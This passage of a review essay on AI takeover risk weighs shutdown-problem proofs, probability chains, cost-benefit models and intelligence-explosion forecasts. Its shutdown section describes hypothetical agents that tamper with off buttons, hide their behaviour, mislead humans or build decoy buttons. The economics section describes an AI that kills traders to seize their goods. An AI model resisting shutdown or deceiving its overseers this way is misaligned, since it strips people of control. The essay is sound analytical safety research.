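Both replies depend on what the agent values. A request to stop wouldn't persuade the chess robot, because the robot would learn only that its games were about to end. Thorstad says that anyone who expects such agents to cause a catastrophe must explain why they would be so confused about human preferences, or care so little about them, even after an emphatic warning. He notes that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, but won't eat him. This is a fair point about what Thornley's theorem leaves unproved, but Thorstad's own reply needs evidence that machines would care enough about human preferences.

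Thornley had already given part of an answer in 2024. Developers could reward an agent in training for leaving the button alone, but it might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering they tested. It could still hide its behaviour, mislead people about whether to press the button, enlist other agents or build a decoy button. Or its aversion to tampering might be strong enough in training but too weak when it found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either possibility.

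Thorstad is more optimistic about how training generalises. In criticising Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, he argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, it might infer that it should honour an unfamiliar request to shut down. The comparison is reasonable when the model recognises the request and has no strong reason to refuse it, but Thornley's harder cases involve a capable agent that could gain from finding a kind of tampering its trainers didn't think of.

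The reply about respecting requests has another gap. An agent might prefer carrying on without being asked to stop over stopping when asked, and prefer either to defying a request. It would obey every request it received, but it would also have a reason to prevent requests, perhaps by hiding what it was doing. Thorstad's version of the problem requires agents not to prevent requests, but in his enriched model the agent chooses only after the human has had the chance to make one. A robot that treats requests as useful evidence has less reason to avoid them, but that argument relies again on the assumptions of the off-switch game.

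### The cost of not caring about time

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to break Completeness by training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent would prefer five facts to four in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one. Adding a fact to one of them wouldn't create a preference, whereas the chess robot's indifference depends on its credit being exactly 1,000 games.

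Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for different lengths of time. It would therefore have no incentive to delay its shutdown. He argues that such an agent could still be useful.

Thorstad objects that this imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. He discusses experiments in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where stepping on a button delays the end of the game. The agents learned to choose randomly between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either.

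Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 100. An agent that always presses the button to get the long game collects 100 coins, while one that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness gives both agents the maximum score, because it compares an agent only with the best possible performance in a game of the same length. Thorstad compares the second agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off not having paid their taxes. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

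The proposal does have the drawback raised in the objection, but much of that drawback is intended, because an agent that prolongs its run whenever this would help it collect more coins has a reason to resist shutdown. Whether the drawback is acceptable depends on how likely dangerous resistance is without the proposal, and on how much useful work requires an agent to care how long it runs. A designer might reasonably accept it for a powerful autonomous system but not for a program that sorts photographs.

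*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine the approaches. It treats Thornley's problem as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a human, and argues for both uncertainty about what the human wants and preferences that leave some options unranked. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outrank another, however much of the other is at stake. If obeying a shutdown instruction had this kind of priority, no opportunity could outweigh it. That would address Thornley's worry that a trained aversion to disobedience might be too weak, but not the worry that it might be too narrow, because the agent would still have to recognise every form of disobedience.

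### Which assumptions fit real machines

The safety result in the off-switch game depends on the robot treating a human's decision as good evidence about what it should want. In Thornley's theorem, the danger comes from an agent whose preference about shutdown doesn't change with the human's decision, and whose objection to tampering, if any, is too weak to prevent it. Neither proof provides evidence about which description fits a trained system.

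*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that trained systems will usually act as if their goals were settled, which would make the off-switch game a poor guide to them. But it calls the game the strongest available reply to its own argument. It also discusses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's rival view that rewarding deference and penalising resistance in training could make deference a stable trait. If so, the conjecture holds only where the effects of that training don't carry over to unfamiliar situations.

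Shutdown tests like those of Schlatter and colleagues can show whether a model resists in a particular situation, but a model that complies might be treating the request as evidence that it should shut down, might have a trained aversion to tampering, or might simply not have noticed that it could resist. The mathematical models predict different behavior when the person at the switch becomes less reliable. A robot in the off-switch game should start to bypass a person who makes too many mistakes, whereas an agent with a strong aversion to tampering should leave the switch alone no matter who controls it.

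## Probability chains and cost-benefit models

Whether machines would leave their off switches alone is only one of the uncertainties in the takeover argument. A probability chain gives each uncertainty a number and multiplies the numbers together. If A, B and C must all happen, then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The chain rule of probability is a theorem, so a critic has to dispute the numbers or the choice of steps. The numbers are usually *credences*, a person's degrees of belief stated as probabilities. Carlsmith assigned credences to his six steps in 2021 and asked readers to treat them as very tentative. He thought rough figures would still be more informative than a phrase like "significant risk".

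### What small changes do to the total

The table shows his figures, with the running total after each step. In the next two columns, the probabilities for the first five steps are ten percentage points lower and higher, respectively. The last column gives the median answers of a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, who reviewed the same six steps for the firm Good Judgment in 2023.

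| Step, given all the earlier ones | 2021 figure | Running total | Ten points lower | Ten points higher | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 30% | 50% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 14% | 55% | 75% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 95% | 40% |
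| **Product** | **5.1%** | | **1.8%** | **12.0%** | **0.2%** |

Changing the steps' probabilities by ten percentage points can move the total from 1.8% to 12%, and few people could justify giving a step 40% rather than 50%. Carlsmith got a range of about 1% to 40% when he entered his own low and high estimates, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Small changes to the steps would have been enough, since raising each of the first five by 15% of its value (from 40% to 46%, for example) doubles the total.

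The superforecasters gave higher figures than his for the first three steps and much lower ones for the last three. They disagree most about whether machines that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower nearly everyone. Replacing only his 40% for that step with their 5% lowers his total from 5.1% to 0.6%. The chain helps locate the disagreement, even if it can't settle it.

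When the superforecasters gave a probability for all six steps together, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the separate steps. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because the median of several people's products needn't equal the product of their medians. People may also answer differently when they judge all the steps at once.

### From a chain to a network

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project rebuilt the chain as a causal network, a diagram in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. The network has about 150 elements, including six nodes that hold the probabilities of the six steps. Users can set these probabilities themselves or use those of the experts whom Open Philanthropy asked to review the original report. The reviewers' median implied a risk of about 9%, but their answers varied enormously,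 and a few didn't accept the six steps at all.

A second group of nodes uses the track record of similar claims instead of the steps in the chain. These claims include past predictions of catastrophe and past forecasts about transformative technology. The user decides how much weight to give these comparisons relative to the chain. This makes another judgment explicit, but nobody knows how to measure the right weights.

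The network also replaces each single probability with a spread of possible values. Suppose that catastrophe takes two steps, and that each step's probability could equally well be 10% or 90%. If the two are independent, the product is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The average is 25%, the same as if each probability were exactly 50%, but the median is 9%. Applying a wide enough spread to Carlsmith's figures lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% and leaves the average almost unchanged.

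Being less sure doesn't make the world safer. If we instead suppose that *survival* takes two steps with the same spread, the median chance of survival is 9%, so the median risk is 91%. Anyone deciding what to do needs the average risk, which this kind of uncertainty doesn't change.

Participants in a workshop on the network objected that a single step can cover very different situations. If alignment is difficult, a reckless developer might deploy a misaligned system while a careful one deploys an aligned system that helps defend against it, or every system might be misaligned. Both situations satisfy the third step, but a takeover is much easier in the second. If disempowerment has a probability of 10% where people have such defenders and 70% where they don't, and the two cases are equally likely, the average is 40%, which is far from the probability in either case. The participants also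 thought that the step involving a trillion dollars of damage fits some scenarios poorly, such as one in which an AI system gains control through legitimate business and quiet manipulation.

More nodes could separate these cases, though each would need its own probability. A defender of the network argued that it is normal to rely partly on judgment, since epidemiologists calculate how a virus spreads but must judge how the public will react, and nobody has an equation for whether a particular government will build nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair, except that epidemiologists have seen how the public reacted to earlier epidemics. The network meets Cowen's modest demand to show the assumptions, but there are no earlier takeovers to check it against.

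### Whether long chains make risks look small

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance and multiplied them to get about 2%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky points out that after Trump had done the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of completing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

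Yudkowsky blames three habits for such underestimates. People don't revise the probability of a later stage enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer to give each stage a middling probability, so a long enough list can make any outcome look unlikely. Ten stages at 80% each multiply to about 11%, and twenty multiply to about 1%.

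The first habit matters most when the steps share a cause. In the two-step example, suppose that there are two equally likely worlds, one where alignment is easy and both steps have a probability of 10%, and one where it is hard and both have 90%. Each step considered alone has a probability of 50%, which suggests a total of 25%. But the true total is

(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) / 2 = 41%

because the first step is evidence that we are in the hard world, which raises the probability of the second to 82%. The causal network doesn't represent this, since it varies the steps independently.

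A commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* remarks that the multiplication rule still holds. The errors are failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones and treating optional stages as required. Forecasters who do well in tournaments also break questions into stages, according to a participant quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. Conditioning on earlier stages can lower the probability of a later one as well as raise it. For example, a trillion dollars of damage by AI systems would show that they were dangerous, but it would also frighten governments into acting.

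The errors are hard to rule out, as a more recent exchange shows. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training leaves them misaligned, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that people don't stop them after a near miss, and 80% that they could then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. The blogger said that each probability was already conditional on the earlier stages.

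Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying this doesn't mean one has done it. If ordinary training has failed, for instance, alignment may be harder than it looked, so better methods may be more likely to fail too. Doubling that 30% to 60% doubles the total to 5.2%. Harms also listed routes the chain leaves out, such as deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of influence to machines that outcompete people. The blogger had separately given misuse 8%, three times the chain's total, but a person using an obedient machine to seize power would not be an AI takeover in the sense used here.

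Harms shows that the same method can also produce a high estimate of risk. Someone who splits the next hundred years into single years, and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, gets a 63% chance of doom. Nate Soares has a shorter list of things that must go right, and puts the chance of ruin above 90%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he calls Carlsmith's estimate of 5% much too low.

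Six steps at 70% each have a combined probability of 12%. The risk of catastrophe is therefore 12% if catastrophe requires all six steps, and 88% if survival does. The first framing fits if people could intervene at several points and an improvised response might be good enough. The second fits if one misaligned system anywhere would be enough for catastrophe and nobody could stop it. Soares accepts that his hurdles are correlated too, which makes the chance of survival higher than the product of their probabilities. He thinks they all depend on how competently humanity responds, and he isn't hopeful about that.

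Carlsmith anticipated much of this dispute. He called his total a lower bound, because power-seeking machines could cause a catastrophe without all six steps, and he would have added a percentage point or two for this. He also tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, since he already knew the result of the longer version. Shortening a chain also has a drawback, because a single step can hide several things that all have to happen.

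### Scenarios for underwriters

Every probability chain starts from a scenario that somebody has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to look for the others. It divides catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. One team would write detailed scenarios to move events from the third group into the second, and insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each scenario is and what it would cost. The two teams would stay independent, so that the people who write a scenario don't also assess its risk.

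American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. In 2024, a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the exact amount of radioactive caesium, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind. No such attack had happened, but these details let insurers look up which buildings and workers they covered.

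In its simplest form, the mathematics treats catastrophes as arriving at random at a steady average rate, each with a loss drawn from the same distribution:

total loss up to time t = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the yearly rate of events multiplied by the average loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI accidents have so far cost $1 billion a year. Scenario writers add a $200 billion failure that underwriters expect once in 50 years and a $10 trillion failure that they expect once in 1,000 years. The expected yearly loss is then 1 + 4 + 10 = $15 billion, of which the historical record accounts for only $1 billion.

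The procedure can also reduce fear if it shows that a vivid story depends on a series of unlikely events. Carpenter and colleagues accept that it can't remove the deepest uncertainty, because nobody knows how much remains unimagined. It suits some steps of the takeover argument better than others. Underwriters could work on scenarios in which misaligned systems damage a power grid or a bank, because grids and banks have failed before and their owners know what they would lose. But a permanent loss of control can happen only once, so it makes little sense to assign it a steady rate of arrival, and it has no obvious price.

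### What these numbers measure

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the median was 5% and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

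The models' agreement doesn't make the 10% estimate more credible. It may reflect only what they have in common, including much of their training text, just as scientific models can agree because they share an assumption. Kauk says that the answers are not independent judgments and probably echo published surveys. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. More expensive models gave higher estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7% for the cheapest models to about 13% for the most expensive. That might reflect greater capability, but price is a rough proxy for capability, and longer reasoning barely changed the estimates.

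Surveys of people measure what they believe, and surveys of language models measure what their training leads them to write. Neither measures how often takeovers happen, and neither can build a track record as a weather forecaster can, because at most one permanent takeover can happen. If none has happened by 2070, someone who said 5% will have given that outcome a probability of 95%, and someone who said 50% will have given it 50%. The result would favour the first forecast over the second by less than two to one. The early steps of a chain are easier to score, because people will find out whether anyone has built systems with the specified abilities.

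### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Economists usually take such a probability as given and ask what to do about it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones starts with the value that American government agencies put on saving a life, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

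In his model, people face a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. Until then they divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. They should spend until the last dollar would do as much good as consumption, which gives

share spent / share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption, so a value of $10 million becomes about 180, the number of years an average American would take to consume that much. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, Jones gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so it could be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP to reduce the risk.

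To get a fuller answer he needs to know how the risk responds to spending. He assumes that half of the 1% risk is unavoidable, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years × share of GDP spent)

The best share is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^1.58 = 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives:

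| Change to the inputs | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as a modest extra generation | 29.5% |

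Jones also ran the model ten million times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges he chose. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%, mostly where the risk was small or hard to reduce. These results don't count the welfare of future generations, so his case for spending doesn't depend on caring about the distant future.

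The 65% is the share of model runs that justified spending at least 1%, not a real-world probability. The initial risk is an input to the model, and Jones drew it from between 0% and 2%, with every value equally likely. When he widened the range to 10%, the share rose to 86%. He treats a 1% risk as a conservative benchmark, partly because the median AI researcher in a large survey gave 5% or 10%, so the calculation rests on the same kind of opinion as Kauk's comparison.

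The superforecasters' answers show how much the result depends on this input. With their direct estimate of 1%, the optimal spending is the baseline 15.8% of GDP, but with the 0.2% implied by their estimates for the separate steps, it is zero. This comparison only illustrates the sensitivity, since their forecasts run to 2070 and cover disempowerment as well as death. The effectiveness of spending is equally uncertain, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the risk. The model also includes only the value of lives, so a takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would count as no loss.

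Other economists ask whether to build the technology at all. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suppose that transformative AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year but might cause extinction when it takes over. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone assigns to such a catastrophe.) With moderate risk aversion and a 3% discount rate, they find that society should develop it only if that one-off risk is below 0.28%. If the risk instead continues and grows with consumption, society should never develop it. Jones reports that in his earlier model of this choice, fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. These models calculate how much risk is worth accepting for a given expected gain, without estimating the actual risk.

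One reply to Cowen's challenge puts a takeover inside an economic model. It starts with a textbook market, in which people trade goods they already own, and makes one of the traders an AI that can kill the others and take everything before trading begins. The model always has an equilibrium in which the AI does this, and no other equilibrium leaves the AI better off. If the AI and two other traders each own 10 units of grain, the AI gets 10 by trading and 30 by killing the others.

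The result follows almost immediately from the assumption that killing always works and uses no resources, and the model's author concedes that it doesn't address whether a real AI could kill people this way. Suppose that a failed attempt would leave the AI with no grain. If its utility is simply the amount of grain it has, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 1/3. If extra grain matters less the more it has, with utility equal to the square root of the amount, the threshold rises to about 58%. A commenter pointed out that the people in this market also produce nothing, so the AI loses nothing when they die. If they worked, the AI would have to compare what it could seize once with what it could gain by trading with them for years.

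## Forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself

The economic models assume that a powerful AI arrives. Takeoff forecasts address how, and how quickly, AI might move beyond human-level research ability. Speed matters to the takeover argument because people who notice a misaligned system need time to correct it.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues argue that the explosion may not follow, because although better machines speed up research, research gets harder as the easy improvements run out.

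### The growth equation

Most forecasts weigh these two effects with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a system can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Then

rate of improvement of A = c × A^(1 − b) × (research effort)^k

Here c is a constant, and k measures how much extra effort helps. With k = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement. Economists usually expect k to be below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The other exponent, b, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, the same effort always gives the same percentage improvement. The higher b is, the more that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

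Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes

rate of improvement of A = c × A^(1 − b) × A^k = c × A^(1 + k − b)

and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × A^(k − b)

Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves if k is greater than b, and slows down if k is less than b. Forecasters usually express this with the *returns to research*, r = k/b, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress speeds up only if r is greater than 1.

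Each doubling of A takes 2^(b − k) times as long as the one before. The table shows the doubling times for two values of b, with k = 1 and a first doubling of six months.

| | b = 0.5 (r = 2) | b = 1.5 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| First four doublings | 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months | 6, 8.5, 12 and 17 months |
| Time to become 32 times better | 17 months | 5.6 years |
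| Time to become about 1,000 times better | 20 months | 37 years |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings fit into 6/(1 − 0.707) = 20.5 months, so the equation makes A infinite by then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. A cannot actually become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before that point. In the second case, the software keeps improving for ever, but more and more slowly.

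The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) average some published estimates to get k = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. With these values and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster than today after about 17 months. But k = 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas the usual assumption is that it less than doubles because researchers duplicate each other's work. With the same r and k = 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months.

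Ord also points out that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He regards it as a kind of lower bound, since the artificial researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Chan and colleagues extend the equation to more capable systems by assuming that capability gains proportionally increase the effective number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

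### Self-improvement that stalls

Some programs already improve themselves without setting off runaway improvement. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run, and programmers often use a compiler to translate its own source code. Suppose they add a technique that makes translated programs run 20% faster. The old compiler translates the new source code into a new compiler, which then translates the same source code again. This second translation produces a compiler that itself runs 20% faster. A third produces an identical copy, because a faster compiler only makes the same translation in less time. The compiler doesn't improve further until a programmer thinks of another technique.

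In the growth equation, research effort rises with A. This isn't true of the compiler, because a faster compiler does almost nothing to help find the next technique. It would be true of an AI system that could think of new techniques, but Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why that system's progress might still be a temporary "growth spurt".

Two things can limit how much AI improves itself. One is a low ceiling. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency. The other is a part of the work that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose that training a system involves two processes that each use 1 unit of computing power. If AI cuts the computing power for one of them to a tenth, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1. Cutting it to zero would reduce the total only to 1, so the gains soon stop unless AI can improve the other process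 too.

Delays in the feedback loop can also limit growth. In the growth equation, every improvement feeds back into research immediately, but Ord argues that each pass through the loop takes time. For example, a company may have to train a new system before it can use what the last one discovered. He proves that A can become infinite in finite time only if the duration of each pass shrinks towards zero quickly enough, and he thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could make the passes arbitrarily short.

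Frontier training runs can take three months or more. If each generation in the first case took at least three months and brought one doubling, the software would become 1,000 times better after about 34 months instead of 20. That time would be shorter if some generations brought several doublings. A minimum generation length therefore prevents infinite improvement in a finite time but still allows very fast growth.

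### Estimates of the returns to research

If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the efficiency of AI systems has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, these are rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

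He compares this with earlier estimates, some of which are in the table. The two middle rows come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), and the last row is Tadepalli's own.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, efficiency of training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
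| Language models, mainly efficiency in use | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but three of the four ranges include values below 1. The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the authors who had published papers in a field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Chan and colleagues add that software improved while companies were rapidly buying more chips. Some of the improvement probably depended on those chips, so r could be lower if computing power stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them could make r higher.

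Even a good estimate of r from past data might not apply. Economists have checked this kind of equation against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than the growth it would have to describe here. The value of r must also eventually fall below 1, because software cannot improve without limit. Chan and colleagues say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

Tadepalli thinks r is incomplete, because the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of the original GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much work AI systems do on tasks they can already perform, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks they can perform at all. An explosion needs both to grow quickly enough. If only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need people limit the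 pace of research. If only capability grows, the same computers must divide their work among more tasks.

His central estimate of the returns for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his 200,000 simulations. He warns that this figure, like Jones's 65%, is a share of model runs rather than a real-world probability. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

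These estimates mostly concern a future in which AI has taken over the research, or is steadily doing so. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For the loop to sustain itself, they calculate, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain, based on how much faster engineers report working, is about 9%, though they think it has been rising.

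Like the data, researchers' opinions are unsettled. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

### Whether computing power would be a bottleneck

Artificial researchers would need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. Suppose a company suddenly has ten times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments. Progress will speed up a great deal if they can replace large experiments with small ones and careful thought. Otherwise, most of them will be waiting for chips.

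In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether computing power and labour are substitutes or complements in AI research. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, which would allow an explosion. Their other model assumes that useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest AI systems do. In that model, the two are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Whitfill and Wu call the result highly sensitive to how AI research works, and they had limited data on both computing power and wages.

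More efficient software doesn't by itself avoid the second result. It reduces the computing power needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion, so an experiment that has to be a tenth of the size of a full run still uses a tenth as much computing power. The artificial researchers would have to find ways to learn more from relatively small experiments. Chan and colleagues regard it as an open question whether artificial researchers could do so, though they note that people can already predict some features of large systems from very small ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic, because past improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

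Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on the final training of its products, and most of the rest on experiments. This shows how heavily researchers rely on experiments when they have the chips, but not how much progress they would lose by running fewer. A company could find that out by giving some of its teams less computing power.

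### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad criticises the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and thinks it rests on implausible assumptions about growth. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single slow part of the process can hold up the rest, and that physical limits eventually stop rapid growth. He adds that in areas such as chess, huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance.

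The growth equation already includes the first of these points, since b is greater than 0 whenever ideas get harder to find. Thorstad's argument then depends on b being greater than k. Chan and colleagues accept that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed far more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. They reply that a better AI system, unlike a better crop, might do most of the research in its own field. Computer chips don't fit either side's argument neatly. Better chips help engineers design the next ones, and chip companies have still needed more and more engineers, but the engineers have always done a large part of the work themselves.

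Ord replies to the point about limits that a model can be useful without holding forever. If software improved a thousandfold before it reached a limit, the limit would be little comfort to people who had to deal with the result. The chess argument depends partly on how skill is measured. On the usual rating scale, every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence, so the claim "orders of magnitude more intelligent" is hard to defend or refute.

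Thorstad makes a strong case against the claim that an intelligence explosion is inevitable or unlimited, but he doesn't rule out a tenfold or hundredfold speed-up that lasts a year or two. His point about bottlenecks holds up best against the replies, because Whitfill and Wu's two models give opposite results on it and nobody yet has the data to choose between them.

### Two models of when AI research becomes automatic

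The best-known attempt to put a date on this is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, which the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues released in December 2025. It relies mainly on *time horizons*, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Some forecasters use a stricter version that requires an 80% chance.

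The model has three stages. In the first, AI systems take over all the programming in an AI company. In the second, they match the best human researchers' "research taste", their judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. In the third, they improve themselves until they are far better than people at virtually all mental tasks. The forecasters estimate when the first stage ends by extending the trend in time horizons, adjusting for the supply of chips and staff and for AI's help with research.

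In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a much smaller model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He worked on it for about 15 hours. It replaces the separate skills with a single number, the share of AI research that machines can do, and uses a version of the growth equation:

rate of improvement of A = (human labour / share of work left to humans)^p × (computing power)^q × A^(1 − b)

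If machines can do 99% of the work, the staff can all work on the remaining 1%, which then gets 100 times as much labour. But Kwa assumes steeply diminishing returns to labour. With an exponent of p = 0.25, which is within his range, 100 times the labour makes research only 100^0.25 = 3.2 times as fast. Much of the progress in his model therefore comes from growth in computing power, which he assumes rather than derives.

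| | AI Futures Model | METR's simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Can AI take over all the work? | Yes | No, the share only approaches 100% |
| Median date | Programming fully automated in late 2029 (Kokotajlo's inputs) or late 2030 (Lifland's) | 99% of AI research automated in 2032 |
| Inputs that matter most | Whether growth in time horizons keeps accelerating | How fast ideas get harder to find, and how much extra efficiency it takes to automate more work |
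| Where the inputs come from | Some from data, the rest "intuitive guesses" | "Basically educated guesses" |

Kwa found that changing one parameter in the larger model, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast for the automation of programming from 2028 to 2049. He left time horizons out of his own model for this reason. He also made some deliberately cautious assumptions, including that machines never do all the work, and his median forecast was still in the early 2030s.

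So the rough date doesn't depend on the details Kwa removed. But he based his model on the larger one and took many of his inputs from similar sources, so the agreement between the two is weak evidence that the date is right. He wanted to test his model on earlier years but considered this infeasible because AI had automated hardly any research before 2025.

The two models also cover different periods. Kwa uses his model to forecast how long it will take to automate research, but not what happens afterwards. The AI Futures Model also covers the explosion itself, and its results vary widely. If better research taste were the only thing driving progress, each doubling in the median case would take 20% longer than the one before, so progress would slow down. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter. After adjusting the results with his own judgement, Lifland put a 30% chance on going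 from automated programming to superintelligence in less than a year, and 60% on less than three years.

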